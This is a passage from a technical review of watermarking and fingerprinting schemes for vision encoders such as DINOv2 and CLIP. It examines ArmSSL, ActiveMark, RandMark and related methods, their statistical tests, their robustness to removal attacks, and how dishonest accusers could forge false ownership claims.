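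Most current encoders are vision transformers, not the older ResNets in these experiments, so the team also watermarked a vision transformer trained with DINOv2. The p-value was 2.13 × 10⁻³² with embedding access and 3.07 × 10⁻²⁵ with classifier access. After full fine-tuning it was 9.59 × 10⁻¹⁸, and it stayed far below 0.05 with 60% of the weights removed. The watermark evidently isn't limited to ResNets. The team reports only p-values for this encoder, so it isn't clear how much the watermark reduced accuracy or whether DECREE would detect it.

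The exact exponents of the p-values deserve little weight here too. For the CIFAR-10 task on the watermarked SimCLR encoder, the paper gives a p-value of 3.43 × 10⁻²⁶ in one table and 3.26 × 10⁻⁴⁵ in another, though both tables list the same accuracy of 86.6%.

### Thieves who know about the watermark

A thief may also learn how ArmSSL works, or even obtain the owner's secrets. Jiang and colleagues tested three levels of knowledge.

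In the first test, the thief knows the trigger but not the embedding method or the probe images, and uses the trigger to plant a backdoor of their own on top of the watermark. The attack failed on all eight tasks. The p-value fell on seven of them and was still 4.86 × 10⁻⁴³ on the eighth. The owner measures how much the trigger lowers the probability of an image's original class, and the new backdoor lowered it further by pushing triggered images towards a different class. The attack also reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 14.4 points.

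In the second attack, the thief knows the method and the probe images but not the trigger. The thief retrains the encoder to ignore a trigger of their own choosing, hoping it will also forget the real one. The highest p-value afterwards was 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁰. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on six tasks, by 4.0 on another, and by 7.3 on traffic signs.

The third thief knows everything and trains the encoder to undo the watermark. A strong version of this attack removed the watermark but made the encoder useless. A weaker version removed it on traffic signs and house numbers, the two tasks least like the owner's training data, and lowered accuracy by about 20%. On the other tasks, the p-values rose to very close to 0.05.

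Jiang and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that the watermark keeps a low p-value for as long as the model remains usable. A p-value that rises from 10⁻¹⁷ to almost 0.05 has lost nearly all its value as evidence and would not satisfy a court that required 0.001. The results suggest instead that a thief who knows all the owner's secrets can defeat the watermark, but that doing so makes the model perform much worse on at least some tasks.

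The ArmSSL paper repeats the third attack with embedding access, using three learning rates, each a thousand times larger than the one before. The two smaller rates had almost no effect, and the largest destroyed both the watermark and the encoder. An intermediate rate might remove the watermark with less damage to the encoder, so these tests don't establish how much accuracy a thief would have to sacrifice to remove it.

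The team calls the third thief extremely improbable. That may be true before a dispute, but an owner who proves ownership in court may have to show the trigger and the probe images to the other side. Anyone who sees them could use them to attack the watermark in the next stolen copy.

### No test on extracted copies

All the stolen encoders in these experiments were direct copies, some fine-tuned or pruned. Jiang and colleagues describe extraction as a separate line of research. SSLGuard simulates a thief to make its trigger work on extracted copies, but ArmSSL has no equivalent.

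Extraction could therefore remove ArmSSL's watermark, as it has removed other trigger watermarks. *MeMark* (2026) reports one such case in a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses. A student network trained on the watermarked model's outputs nearly matched it on the main task, with a loss of 2.447 against the original's 2.442. But the student got 44% of the watermark's bits wrong in one test and 53% in the other, while guessing would get 50% wrong. *MeMark* therefore limits its ownership claim to reused or modified copies of the original network.

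ArmSSL might do better for one reason, which is that its triggered images may share neurons with ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues infer this from how well their watermark survives pruning, which is indirect evidence. Sharing neurons could help because *T2S* attributes the loss of watermarks to triggers that use different neurons from normal images. Even if Jiang and colleagues are right, a copier could learn the victim's ordinary embeddings almost perfectly without learning that a small patch should move a frog image's embedding to another cluster.

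The experiment would be easy to run, since the embedding test works on any suspect encoder that returns embeddings. But so far, only ArmSSL's inventors seem to have published tests of it.

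## ActiveMark and RandMark: hidden messages in large vision models

Anyone can download Meta's DINOv2 or the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tune it and build a product on it. Such encoders usually come with a licence, so people may dispute whether a fine-tuned model descends from the released one and falls under its licence.

How much it matters that one model was derived from another depends on the licence. Meta first released DINOv2 under a non-commercial research licence and later moved it to Apache 2.0, so building a commercial product on it is no longer a breach in itself. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) is stricter. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must use the same licence and prominently display "Built with DINOv3". Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. If a company fine-tuned DINOv3 and distributed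 the result as its own work, Meta would have to show where the weights came from.

Anna Chistyakova and Mikhail Pautov have proposed two watermarks for this situation, ActiveMark in October 2025 and RandMark in March 2026. Both use 32-bit messages. The two researchers also published ActiveMark's method under the name ExpressPrint, with nearly the same results and some extra detail.

### Massive activations

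DINOv2 and the CLIP encoder in these experiments are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that update them. The versions used here have 24 blocks. ActiveMark inserts its message between two blocks, so the owner has to choose where.

The choice relies on an observation by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that many transformers contain a few enormous numbers. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around a thousand times the median. In CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of this size, they found fewer than four such numbers. These appeared only in the later blocks, always at the same coordinates within a vector, though in varying patches. Their values hardly depended on the picture.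 Setting the two largest in CLIP to zero considerably reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, but replacing them with their averages barely changed it, so the network seems to use them as constants.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, ran 100 images through each encoder and averaged the five largest magnitudes in every block. The averages jumped at block 12 in CLIP and block 18 in DINOv2. They reasoned that numbers this large strongly influence all the later blocks, so the first block that has them should be a good place for a watermark. They then tried twelve different blocks of CLIP, including these:

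| Block | Images with all 32 bits correct | Average wrong bits | Images with at most 4 wrong bits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16.0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 11.3 | 0% |
| 12 | 93.8% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 96.0% | 0.6 | 98.0% |
| 14 | 48.3% | 1.8 | 61.0% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 0.9 | 81.0% |
| 21 | 93.9% | 0.3 | 94.5% |
| 24 | 0% | 15.9 | 0% |

The sudden improvement at block 12 fits their reasoning, but the poor result at block 14 doesn't, and they don't explain it. Massive activations hardly vary, so they are also an odd guide to where to put a message. ActiveMark always writes into the first channel of the block's representation, whether or not that channel contains a massive activation. Repeating the experiment on MAE, a vision transformer in which Sun and colleagues found no massive activations, would show whether they matter.

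### How ActiveMark writes and reads a message

The owner picks 1,000 random ImageNet images and draws a random 32-bit message $m$ for each. Let $p$ be the part of the encoder before the chosen point and $q$ the part after it. The message that comes out for image $x$ is

$$m' = d\big(q(e(p(x),\, m))\big)$$

Here $e$ is a small two-layer network that takes the first channel of the hidden representation together with the message and returns a replacement for that channel. The decoder $d$, also a two-layer network, turns the final embedding into 32 numbers and rounds each to 0 or 1. The owner freezes $p$ and trains $e$, $d$ and the later blocks together to minimise

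$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert q(p(x)) - \tilde q(p(x)) \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert m - m' \rVert_1$$

where $\tilde q$ is the watermarked version of $q$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones, and the second penalises wrong bits. Embedding the watermark in DINOv2 took about 35 minutes on one A100 processor. Reading it back took four.

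To test a suspect model, the owner runs each image through the model's early blocks, inserts the message with $e$, passes the result through the later blocks, and decodes the output. An image counts as a match if at most $\tau$ of the decoded bits are wrong. The detection rate is the share of the 1,000 images that match.

The tester puts the message into the suspect encoder during the test and checks whether it comes out. The watermark is the encoder's ability to carry messages from $e$ to $d$.

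This makes it unclear how much the 32 bits can identify. Chistyakova and Pautov call the messages user-specific, which suggests that an owner could give each licensee a differently marked copy and later tell which one leaked. But if a marked encoder matches whatever message it is tested for, a test with one licensee's messages would also succeed on another licensee's copy. The researchers could check this by testing with the wrong messages, but they don't report doing so.

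### The chance of matching by luck

Suppose an unmarked encoder gets each bit right with probability $r$, independently of the others. The probability that it matches at least $t$ of $n$ bits is

$$P = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}$$

*The Stable Signature* (2023), a paper on watermarking generated images, uses the same test with $r = 1/2$, treating the bits as fair coin tosses.

With 32 fair bits there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.29 billion, equally likely answers. One has no errors, 32 have one error, 496 have two, 4,960 have three and 35,960 have four. So 41,449 answers have at least 28 bits right, for a probability of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. Chistyakova and Pautov's other account of the method, *ExpressPrint* (2025), limits this probability to 10⁻⁵ per image and therefore allows four errors. Allowing a fifth adds 201,376 answers and raises the probability to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

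Even with five errors allowed, an unmarked encoder should match on only 0.06 of the 1,000 images on average. If the images were independent, the chance of ten or more matches would be about 10⁻¹⁹. But the result is very sensitive to $r$:

| Chance of getting each bit right | Chance of at least 27 right out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |

Researchers who watermark images have found that decoded bits are often biased or correlated, unlike fair coin flips. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a decoder with one bit that averaged 0.95 on unwatermarked images, so it was almost always 1. Whitening, which reduces bias and correlation between bits, lowered the highest average to 0.68. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) examined three image-watermark detectors and found their outputs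 highly biased, highly correlated or both. The false-alarm rates matched the formula only after whitening.

ActiveMark largely avoids this problem because the owner draws a new random message for every image. Even a decoded bit that is always 1 will match a random message half the time. If the bits decoded from the suspect model are independent of the message, the number of matches follows the formula with $r = 1/2$ exactly, however biased or correlated those bits are. This protection would weaken if the owner used one message for all the images. A decoder that gave the same output every time would then match on all 1,000 images or on none, so the extra images would add no evidence.

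### Will an innocent encoder carry the message?

But the suspect's answer may well depend on the message because the tester has just inserted it. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so part of what enters at block 18 can pass through to the end. In the CLIP experiments, part of a message inserted at block 11 got through even though the watermark had failed. The decoder got an average of 11.3 bits wrong, so about 65% were right.

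The original, unwatermarked encoder is the innocent encoder most likely to carry the message. Its early blocks are identical to the marked encoder's, and the owner trained the marked encoder's later blocks to keep nearly the same embeddings. If most of the learning took place in $e$ and $d$, the original might pass the test almost as well as the marked version. As with SSLGuard, the owner might then accuse people who had used only the original.

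Chistyakova and Pautov define independent models to include fine-tuned copies of the unmarked encoder, and they write that the chance of a matching bit was close to 0.5 in their experiments. But they name only two unmarked models in their comparisons, CLIP and a version of DINOv2 with registers (extra learned vectors that the network processes alongside the patches). The detection rate was 0 for both. With only two models, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. Neither model shares the internal coordinates of the watermarked DINOv2, so there was little reason to expect $e$ and $d$ to work on them. Testing the original DINOv2 would take about four minutes.

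### RandMark's random noise

RandMark doesn't look for a special block. The owner again assigns random 32-bit messages to 1,000 ImageNet images, but adds random Gaussian noise to each image to make $K$ slightly different versions. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, fine-tune the encoder, together with $e$ and $d$, so that every version returns the same message:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f(x) - \tilde f(x) \rVert_2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert m - m'_j \rVert_2, \qquad m'_j = d\big(\tilde f(e(x+\varepsilon_j,\, m))\big)$$

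Here $f$ is the original encoder, $\tilde f$ the watermarked one, and $\varepsilon_j$ the noise in version $j$. Presumably, a message that survives small changes to the image is more likely to survive small changes to the weights.

The tester adds noise in the same way and averages the number of wrong bits over the $K$ versions of an image. The image matches if the average is at most $\tau$, and the detection rate is again the share of images that match. RandMark sets $\tau$ with the same binomial formula, although that formula describes a single reading. Averaging several readings should, if anything, make accidental matches rarer.

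The noise also provides a second signal. If it disturbs the same bits in two encoders, the encoders are probably related. RandMark measures this with

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathbb{V}(m'(f)) + \mathbb{V}(m'(g)) - \mathbb{V}\big(m'(f) - m'(g)\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ and $g$ are now the two encoders under comparison and $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance of the decoded bits. This is the covariance of the two sets of bits. It was close to zero for unrelated encoders and positive for copies. The paper sets no threshold for it, and a lawful fine-tune of the unmarked original might also have a positive covariance.

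### Fine-tuning and pruning

For both methods, the researchers fine-tuned every layer of the watermarked encoder for ten passes through the new data. The tasks were sorting product photos into nine categories, segmenting pictures of food and, for ActiveMark only, recognising cat and dog breeds. In separate tests, they pruned the smallest 20% or 40% of the weights. The table gives detection rates for DINOv2. ADV-TRA and IPGuard are earlier methods for identifying classifiers.

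| Suspect | ActiveMark | RandMark | ADV-TRA | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, constant learning rate | 1.000 | – | 0.703 | 0.200 |
| Products, cosine schedule | 0.998 | – | 0.123 | 0.000 |
| Products, schedule not given | – | 0.870 | – | – |
| Pet breeds | 0.842 | – | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| Food segmentation | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 20% pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| 40% pruned | 0.495 | 1.000 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
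| Unmarked DINOv2 with registers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Unmarked CLIP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

RandMark is newer than ActiveMark but not clearly better. It withstood heavy pruning, which removed half of ActiveMark's matches, but it did worse after fine-tuning, the change an ordinary licensee is most likely to make. The RandMark paper doesn't mention ActiveMark and states that no watermark designed for visual foundation models exists yet.

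The papers don't compare the encoders' accuracy before and after watermarking, so we don't know how much accuracy watermarking takes away, if any. They also don't report the accuracy of the pruned copies. If pruning 40% of the weights ruined DINOv2, ActiveMark's weaker result there would hardly matter.

The comparison with ADV-TRA and IPGuard is less impressive than it looks. Both are fingerprinting methods, which identify a classifier by its existing behaviour without altering it. Chistyakova and Pautov had to attach an ImageNet classifier to DINOv2 to use either. Retraining a copied encoder for other classes, or for segmentation, removes much of the behaviour these methods compare.

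RandMark's comparison also seems to mix two datasets. Its classification result is for product photos, but the ADV-TRA score beside it, 0.021, is the one the ActiveMark paper gives for pet breeds. For products, ADV-TRA scored 0.703 or 0.123, depending on the learning-rate schedule.

A separate experiment on CLIP compared RandMark with randomized smoothing, an earlier way of making a watermark withstand small changes to the weights. After five passes of fine-tuning on segmentation, extraction accuracy was 0.97 for RandMark and 0.00 for randomized smoothing. Their segmentation scores were 0.55 and 0.46, respectively. Without a score for unmarked CLIP, we can't tell how much either watermark reduced segmentation performance.

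Earlier encoder watermarks would have been better rivals. Chistyakova and Pautov present ActiveMark as the first watermark for visual foundation models, but Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hufu*, had already watermarked both DINOv2 and CLIP, and SSL-WM's inventors had watermarked CLIP in 2022. Hufu relies on a symmetry of transformers:

$$F(ZP,\, \theta)\,P^{-1} = F(Z,\, P(\theta))$$

Here $F$ is the stack of blocks with weights $\theta$, $Z$ is its input, and $P$ is a secret reordering of the coordinates. Reordering the input and reversing the reordering at the output gives the same result as running a network with reordered weights, $P(\theta)$. One set of weights can therefore perform a second task on reordered inputs with little effect on the first. The owner fine-tunes the encoder so that a decoder can recover a secret vector once the coordinates are back in their normal order.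 This works with any images, so there is no trigger image to leak. Xu and colleagues also use a shadow model during training, as SSLGuard does, to help the watermark survive theft.

### The bounds on false and missed detections

The binomial formula gives the chance of a false match on one image, but an owner needs to know how often the whole test is wrong. Under the cut-offs in both ActiveMark and RandMark, a copy should match on at least 750 of the 1,000 images and an independent encoder on no more than 600. The papers put the chance of a copy matching on fewer than 750 at no more than 10⁻⁶, and the chance of an independent encoder matching on more than 600 at no more than 10⁻⁴.

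To get these figures, the owner samples $M$ copies and $M$ independent encoders and, for each image, counts how often their bits match the message. From these counts, a Clopper-Pearson interval gives cautious limits on the probability of a match: a lower limit for copies and an upper limit for independent encoders. The owner then treats the 1,000 images as independent trials and adds up the probabilities of the totals on the wrong side of the cut-off.

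The calculation uses the probability that one bit matches as the probability that a whole image passes. Suppose a copy gets each bit right with 81% probability, independently of the others. By this calculation, about 810 of 1,000 images would pass. But with 32 bits and up to five errors allowed, each image has only about a 41% chance of passing, so about 415 would pass and the owner would miss the copy. The mistake is harmless for independent encoders, because a whole image is much less likely to pass by luck than a single bit is to match.

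Both papers also set $M$ at 1,000, which would mean 1,000 copies and 1,000 independent encoders, but neither describes such a collection. They report identical figures for the two bounds, even though their watermarks work differently.

RandMark adds another bound that works directly with the number of matching images, which avoids the confusion. If a copy matches on a share $\hat p$ of $N$ images, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance of its scoring below a cut-off of $c$ images is at most

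$$\left(\frac{N p}{c}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{N(1-p)}{N-c}\right)^{N-c}, \qquad p = \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

provided that $p$ is above $c/N$. For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the amount subtracted is 0.039. RandMark's product classifier matched on 87% of images, so $p$ is 0.831 and the chance of falling below 750 is under 10⁻⁹. The food-segmentation copy matched on exactly 75%. Its $p$ is 0.711, below the cut-off, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

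Even the tiny probability for the product classifier applies only to repeated tests of that one copy with similar images, not to another copy fine-tuned differently. As with SSLGuard's verification images, the 1,000 images aren't independent trials, because they all pass through the same suspect, $e$, and $d$. ActiveMark's detection rates for copies of one encoder range from 0.495 to 1.000, while chance variation between images would account for only one or two percentage points. Estimating how often the method detects copies or makes false accusations therefore requires testing more encoders, not just more images.

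The cut-offs are also stricter than necessary if unmarked encoders really score near zero. With them, an owner would fail to identify the copy with 40% of its weights pruned, which matched on 495 images. A cut-off of 100 would identify every copy in the table, but an owner would first have to test many more unmarked encoders, including fine-tuned versions of the original.

### Access and other kinds of copy

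ActiveMark requires access to the suspect model's internals. Chistyakova and Pautov name this as a limitation in *ExpressPrint* and leave a version that works without such access to future work. ActiveMark can still be used if the suspect's maker has published the weights, but not to test a paid service from outside. ArmSSL, which Jiang and colleagues also tested on DINOv2, does not require access to the internals.

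RandMark may need less access, but its paper is inconsistent about what $e$ outputs. One definition says the output is the size of an embedding, while the training formula feeds it into the encoder as if it were a picture. If the formula is right, a tester could send the prepared pictures to a suspect service and decode the embeddings it returns.

A thief could also rearrange a direct copy's weights without changing its outputs. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) describes ways to do this by reordering and rescaling a transformer's weights, and uses them as a watermark by giving each recipient a different arrangement of the same model. After such a change, ActiveMark's $e$ would probably write into the wrong channel, although an owner with both sets of weights might be able to work out the new order. Chistyakova and Pautov didn't test this.

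ActiveMark and RandMark also didn't test extracted copies or a change of architecture. Every copy in their experiments started from the watermarked weights and kept the same encoder architecture. Yet both papers count distilled models as functional copies, even when the architecture differs, and RandMark lists extraction among the attacks it is meant to withstand. An extracted copy would develop its own internal coordinates, so ActiveMark's $e$ would probably fail on it, and $e$ wouldn't fit at all if the new network's vectors had a different length.

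## False ownership claims by a dishonest accuser

The false-positive rates reported so far measure how often an honest accuser who follows the procedure wrongly accuses an innocent model by chance. A dishonest accuser prepares the evidence so that innocent models are judged stolen, and experiments with honest evidence can't measure that risk. For example, SSLGuard's watermark rate was 0.00 on every independent encoder tested, but a decoder that ignored its input and always returned the secret vector would give a rate of 1.00 on any encoder.

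Researchers often leave out the dishonest accuser. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) still describes the dispute as one between a genuine owner and a thief.

### What the accuser gives the judge

Liu and colleagues studied false claims by dishonest accusers and surveyed 16 ownership schemes (11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints). All 16 have the same basic structure. The accuser submits a set of inputs and the responses that a stolen model should give, and the judge checks that both the accuser's model and the suspect model give those responses. Dataset inference also fits this pattern, with the private and public images as its inputs.

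Liu and colleagues add a dated commitment, which few of the schemes mention. Before any dispute, the accuser publishes a short code computed from their model and evidence files. The code doesn't reveal what the files contain, but it no longer matches them if the accuser changes them. The judge accepts a claim only if the accuser's commitment is older than any of the suspect's. A dishonest accuser must therefore prepare the evidence before the suspect model exists.

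This stops people from tailoring evidence to a model they have already seen, but not from preparing evidence that works against almost every model. Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and the changed image, called an adversarial example, often fools other classifiers trained on similar pictures. A watermark test checks for mistakes that the accuser's model and the suspect share. If nearly every model makes those mistakes, sharing them doesn't prove theft, but a judge who tests only those two models can't tell that others make them too.

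### False claims against six schemes

Liu and colleagues made false ownership claims under six schemes for classifiers. Adi, EWE and Li watermark a model by training it to mislabel secret images. DAWN gives some customers wrong answers and checks whether the suspect model gives the same ones. Lukas is a fingerprint based on adversarial examples, and the sixth scheme is the 2021 version of dataset inference.

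The table shows the scores of two innocent suspects, a CIFAR-10 classifier and Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition. The CIFAR-10 suspect differed from the accuser's model in architecture and training images. The strict threshold is the lowest score among known copies. Scores are normalised effect sizes for dataset inference and, for the other schemes, the percentage of the accuser's 100 images that got the expected response.

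| Scheme | CIFAR-10: strict threshold | CIFAR-10: innocent suspect | Amazon: strict threshold | Amazon: innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 48.0 | 94.3 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| EWE | 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Li | 100.0 | 94.3 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 76.0 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Lukas | 87.0 | 94.3 | 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 72.8 | 100 | 8.2 | 99.9 |

All six false claims against Amazon succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the strict threshold stopped the two false claims made under Li and DAWN, although the paper names only Li as an exception. Every false claim succeeded with a more lenient threshold, set halfway between the scores of known copies and known innocent models. Liu and colleagues consider that threshold the most sensible one in practice.

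Preparing the images for a false claim took less than 20 minutes on one processor, plus the time to train a few extra classifiers. An accuser's model with only 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat the lenient thresholds against a CIFAR-10 suspect with 86.3%.

For dataset inference, the Amazon result is more informative about dishonest accusers than the CIFAR-10 result. Dishonest evidence raised the effect size for Amazon's service from 0.0 to 99.9. On CIFAR-10, the test failed even with honest evidence. An innocent classifier scored 90.0, higher than the 72.8 of a real copy, so any threshold low enough to flag the copy would also have flagged the innocent classifier.

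### Forging an encoder watermark

None of these six schemes was designed for encoders. The closest demonstration for encoders, in the SSL-WM paper, targets the watermark by Wu and colleagues, which counts how many labels change when the owner adds a trigger. For a ResNet-18 encoder with this watermark, Lv and colleagues computed a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that makes classifiers mislabel most images. The patch scored 92.32% in downstream classifiers and the real trigger scored 89.01%, so a judge comparing only the scores would favour the forger.

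The forgery works because this watermark makes an encoder sensitive to one patch, and encoders are often sensitive to other patches anyway. However, Lv and colleagues computed their patch for the encoder in dispute and don't show that a patch registered in advance would work on an encoder trained later. The AWEncoder experiments suggest that it might, since noise computed on one encoder also worked on an encoder with a different architecture.

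A thief could also train a second watermark into a stolen encoder. Lv and colleagues answer that the thief could then produce only a version with both watermarks, whereas the owner could produce one with the owner's alone. That answer doesn't help against the patch, which works without any change to the encoder, so the forger's "watermark" is in the owner's original too.

### What the accuser can choose

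Every encoder test in the earlier sections depends on material that a dishonest owner could manipulate unless someone else supplies or checks it. The last column lists choices that could make innocent encoders look stolen. Only the universal patch is based on experimental results. The rest are inferred from how the tests work.

| Test | What the owner supplies | A dishonest choice |
|---|---|---|
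| Density test | Private and unseen images | Private images that most encoders treat as more typical |
| SSLGuard | Images, trigger, decoder, secret vector | A decoder that always returns the secret vector |
| Wu and colleagues | Images, trigger | A universal patch, or images whose labels change easily |
| SSL-WM | Images, trigger | A trigger that hides most of the picture |
| ArmSSL | Probe pairs, trigger | A patch that covers the main object |
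| ActiveMark, RandMark | Images, messages, the networks that write and read them | Networks that can pass a message through most encoders |

The rotation task is harder to abuse, because the owner's predictor would have to work on the unfamiliar coordinates of somebody else's encoder.

SSL-WM shows why the rules need to limit the trigger. DECREE found that a large enough pattern gives all images nearly the same embedding even on a clean encoder, and a classifier would then usually give them the same label. The accuser could also inflate the outlier index by picking ordinary images that the suspect model labels perfectly.

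With SSL-WM, a judge could prevent the second trick by choosing the ordinary images, because the watermark should work on images the owner never used. This is more difficult with ArmSSL, because the owner trains the watermark on the probe pairs they later use as evidence, and other images might give a weaker result even for a real copy. The density test has to use the owner's actual training images, so the judge can't replace them.

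### Rigging the density test

The density test has no scoring network for an accuser to manipulate, but the choice of images is enough to rig it.

Suppose an accuser uses their own encoder to rank 200,000 similar photographs by how typical they are. The accuser then splits them into two piles of 100,000, putting 55% of the more typical half in the "private" pile and 45% in the "unseen" pile. Someone looking through the piles would probably not notice the difference. The accuser trains an encoder on the private pile, so that encoder has a real training trace.

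The arbitrator fits the mixture to half of the private pile and compares the other 50,000 images with 50,000 unseen ones. If the suspect's log-likelihoods correlate at just 0.3 with the accuser's ranking, and both roughly follow bell curves, the two groups will differ by about 0.05 standard deviations. The expected p-value for an innocent suspect is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Random splits don't solve the problem if the accuser draws them. The accuser could draw 1,000 splits, test each on a reference encoder, and keep the one with the highest t-value, which would be about 3.2 on average. The chosen split would still look random, but if the t-values of two innocent encoders have a correlation of 0.5, the test would flag an innocent suspect about 49% of the time at the 0.05 level, instead of 5%.

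The protocol of Dziedzic and colleagues avoids both problems because the arbitrator draws the split before the owner trains the encoder. Liu and colleagues argue that a judge can't protect dataset inference by generating the evidence, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand. This objection is weaker against the density test if the accuser has to commit to the whole pool before the split. The arbitrator's draw would then divide any altered images evenly between the two sides, except for chance differences.

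Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a mathematical reason for relying on random draws. A data owner picks one item at random from $N$ alternatives before a developer collects training data, and later ranks all the alternatives by how strongly the model responds to them. If the model never trained on the chosen item and is independent of the draw, then

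$$\Pr(\text{the item ranks among the top } k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article. The number would rank first by luck at most once in a billion times. This bound holds for any model, so the judge needs no reference models, but it fails if the accuser chooses the number after seeing the rankings. The test also proves only that somebody trained on the data. An extracted copy of an encoder might never be trained on the chosen image and would probably keep little trace of it.

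Even if the split is honest, the accuser could later publish the private images where competitors collect training data. The density test could then flag the encoder of an innocent competitor who had trained on them.

### Registering evidence in advance

Without registration, a false claimant can inspect a suspect model and then choose a key to fit it. *MeMark* describes a claimant who did this with an unmodified model and matched all 32 bits of the output watermark by selecting outputs that the model already favoured. The claimant matched only 18 of the 32 bits stored in the model's internal states by adjusting only the trigger.

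*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a paper on language models, proposes a dated commitment to the short seed behind a fingerprint, so that the owner can't later search for another seed that happens to match somebody else's model. Better error correction wouldn't prevent this, because a forger who works backwards from the suspect model has no errors to correct.

Lv and colleagues suggest computing the trigger from the owner's name and a secret key with a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse. An accuser who has found a useful patch then can't find a name and key that produce it. They could still try many keys and keep one whose trigger happens to work, unless they have to register the key first. The method also doesn't suit SSLGuard well, because training shapes SSLGuard's trigger. A hash could fix the secret vector, but the accuser could still choose the decoder.

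*MeMark* notes that a dishonest accuser could still make a false claim by registering many keys. If each key has a 0.1% chance of matching an innocent model and the chances are independent, someone with 1,000 registered keys has a 63% chance of at least one match. A registry would have to count each owner's keys and require stronger evidence from owners who have more.

Registration also does not stop evidence that works against nearly every model. *SWAP* (2025) describes this threat for soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt CLIP to a task. A dishonest developer registers test images that should also work against prompts other people develop independently.

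Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment. A public release date could serve instead for an encoder like DINOv2, but a company's private encoder may have no date that a judge would trust. Without one, an accuser could tailor the evidence to that encoder.

### Evidence that the judge makes or checks

A judge could demand proof that the accuser generated the evidence correctly. Cryptographic methods can prove that someone ran a computation as specified, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods can't show whether a watermark's owner picked the starting images honestly. For fingerprints, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

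The judge could instead create the evidence. In *iSeal* (2025), a fingerprinting method for language models, the judge assigns both the queries and the expected responses. SSL-WM, ArmSSL and the watermark by Wu and colleagues could work similarly, with the judge issuing a trigger before the owner adds the watermark. But every owner would have to go to the judge for every encoder, including the many that never lead to a dispute. For SSLGuard, the judge would have to supervise the watermarking, which takes hours.

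A more practical check is to run the accuser's test on independent encoders. If it identifies them as stolen too, the judge can reject the claim. This would expose a decoder that always returns the secret vector, a trigger that hides the picture, and many universal patches. It could also reveal a rigged data split if the independent encoders respond to the images in much the same way as the suspect.

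The reference encoders should be secret. If the judge used published ones, an accuser could prepare evidence that incriminates the suspect encoder but not the reference encoders. This is much easier if the accuser can study the suspect encoder first, so the check works best with registration. Training secret encoders is expensive. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser might learn to imitate them through repeated claims, and suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

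A developer can also make a false claim against a model harder to support. Adversarial training lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had not been stolen from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above Adi's lenient threshold of 29.0%. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training take 3 to 30 times as long, which is a heavy burden for a developer who has done nothing wrong.

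### Targeted fingerprints

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to limit the accuser's freedom by requiring a specific response from the suspect model. They first show how an accuser can abuse fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. The accuser can choose very easy images, which good classifiers all label with high confidence, to make unrelated models look alike. In three of six tests, such images brought an innocent model closer to the accuser's model than the average real copy was.

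With FIT-Print, the owner registers a target of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, and adjusts a set of test images until the model's outputs spell it out. In the version called FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from an image $x_i$ and an altered version $x_i + r_i$:

$$b_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \cos\big(M(x_i + r_i),\, M(x_i)\big) \ge \cos(\pi/8) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

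Here $M$ is the model, and $\cos(\pi/8)$ is about 0.92. A bit is therefore +1 if the alteration barely changes the output and −1 if it changes it a lot. The judge calls the suspect a copy if its error rate is below 0.316, which allows at most 80 wrong bits. If every bit were a fair coin toss, a model that was not stolen would be judged a copy less than one time in a billion.

The method identified all 48 copies in the main experiments, including eight extracted ones, and flagged none of the 144 innocent cases. Those cases reuse models derived from four originals, so they are less varied than 144 unrelated models would be. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who adjusted the test images on several independent models, but the error rates of other innocent models stayed above the threshold.

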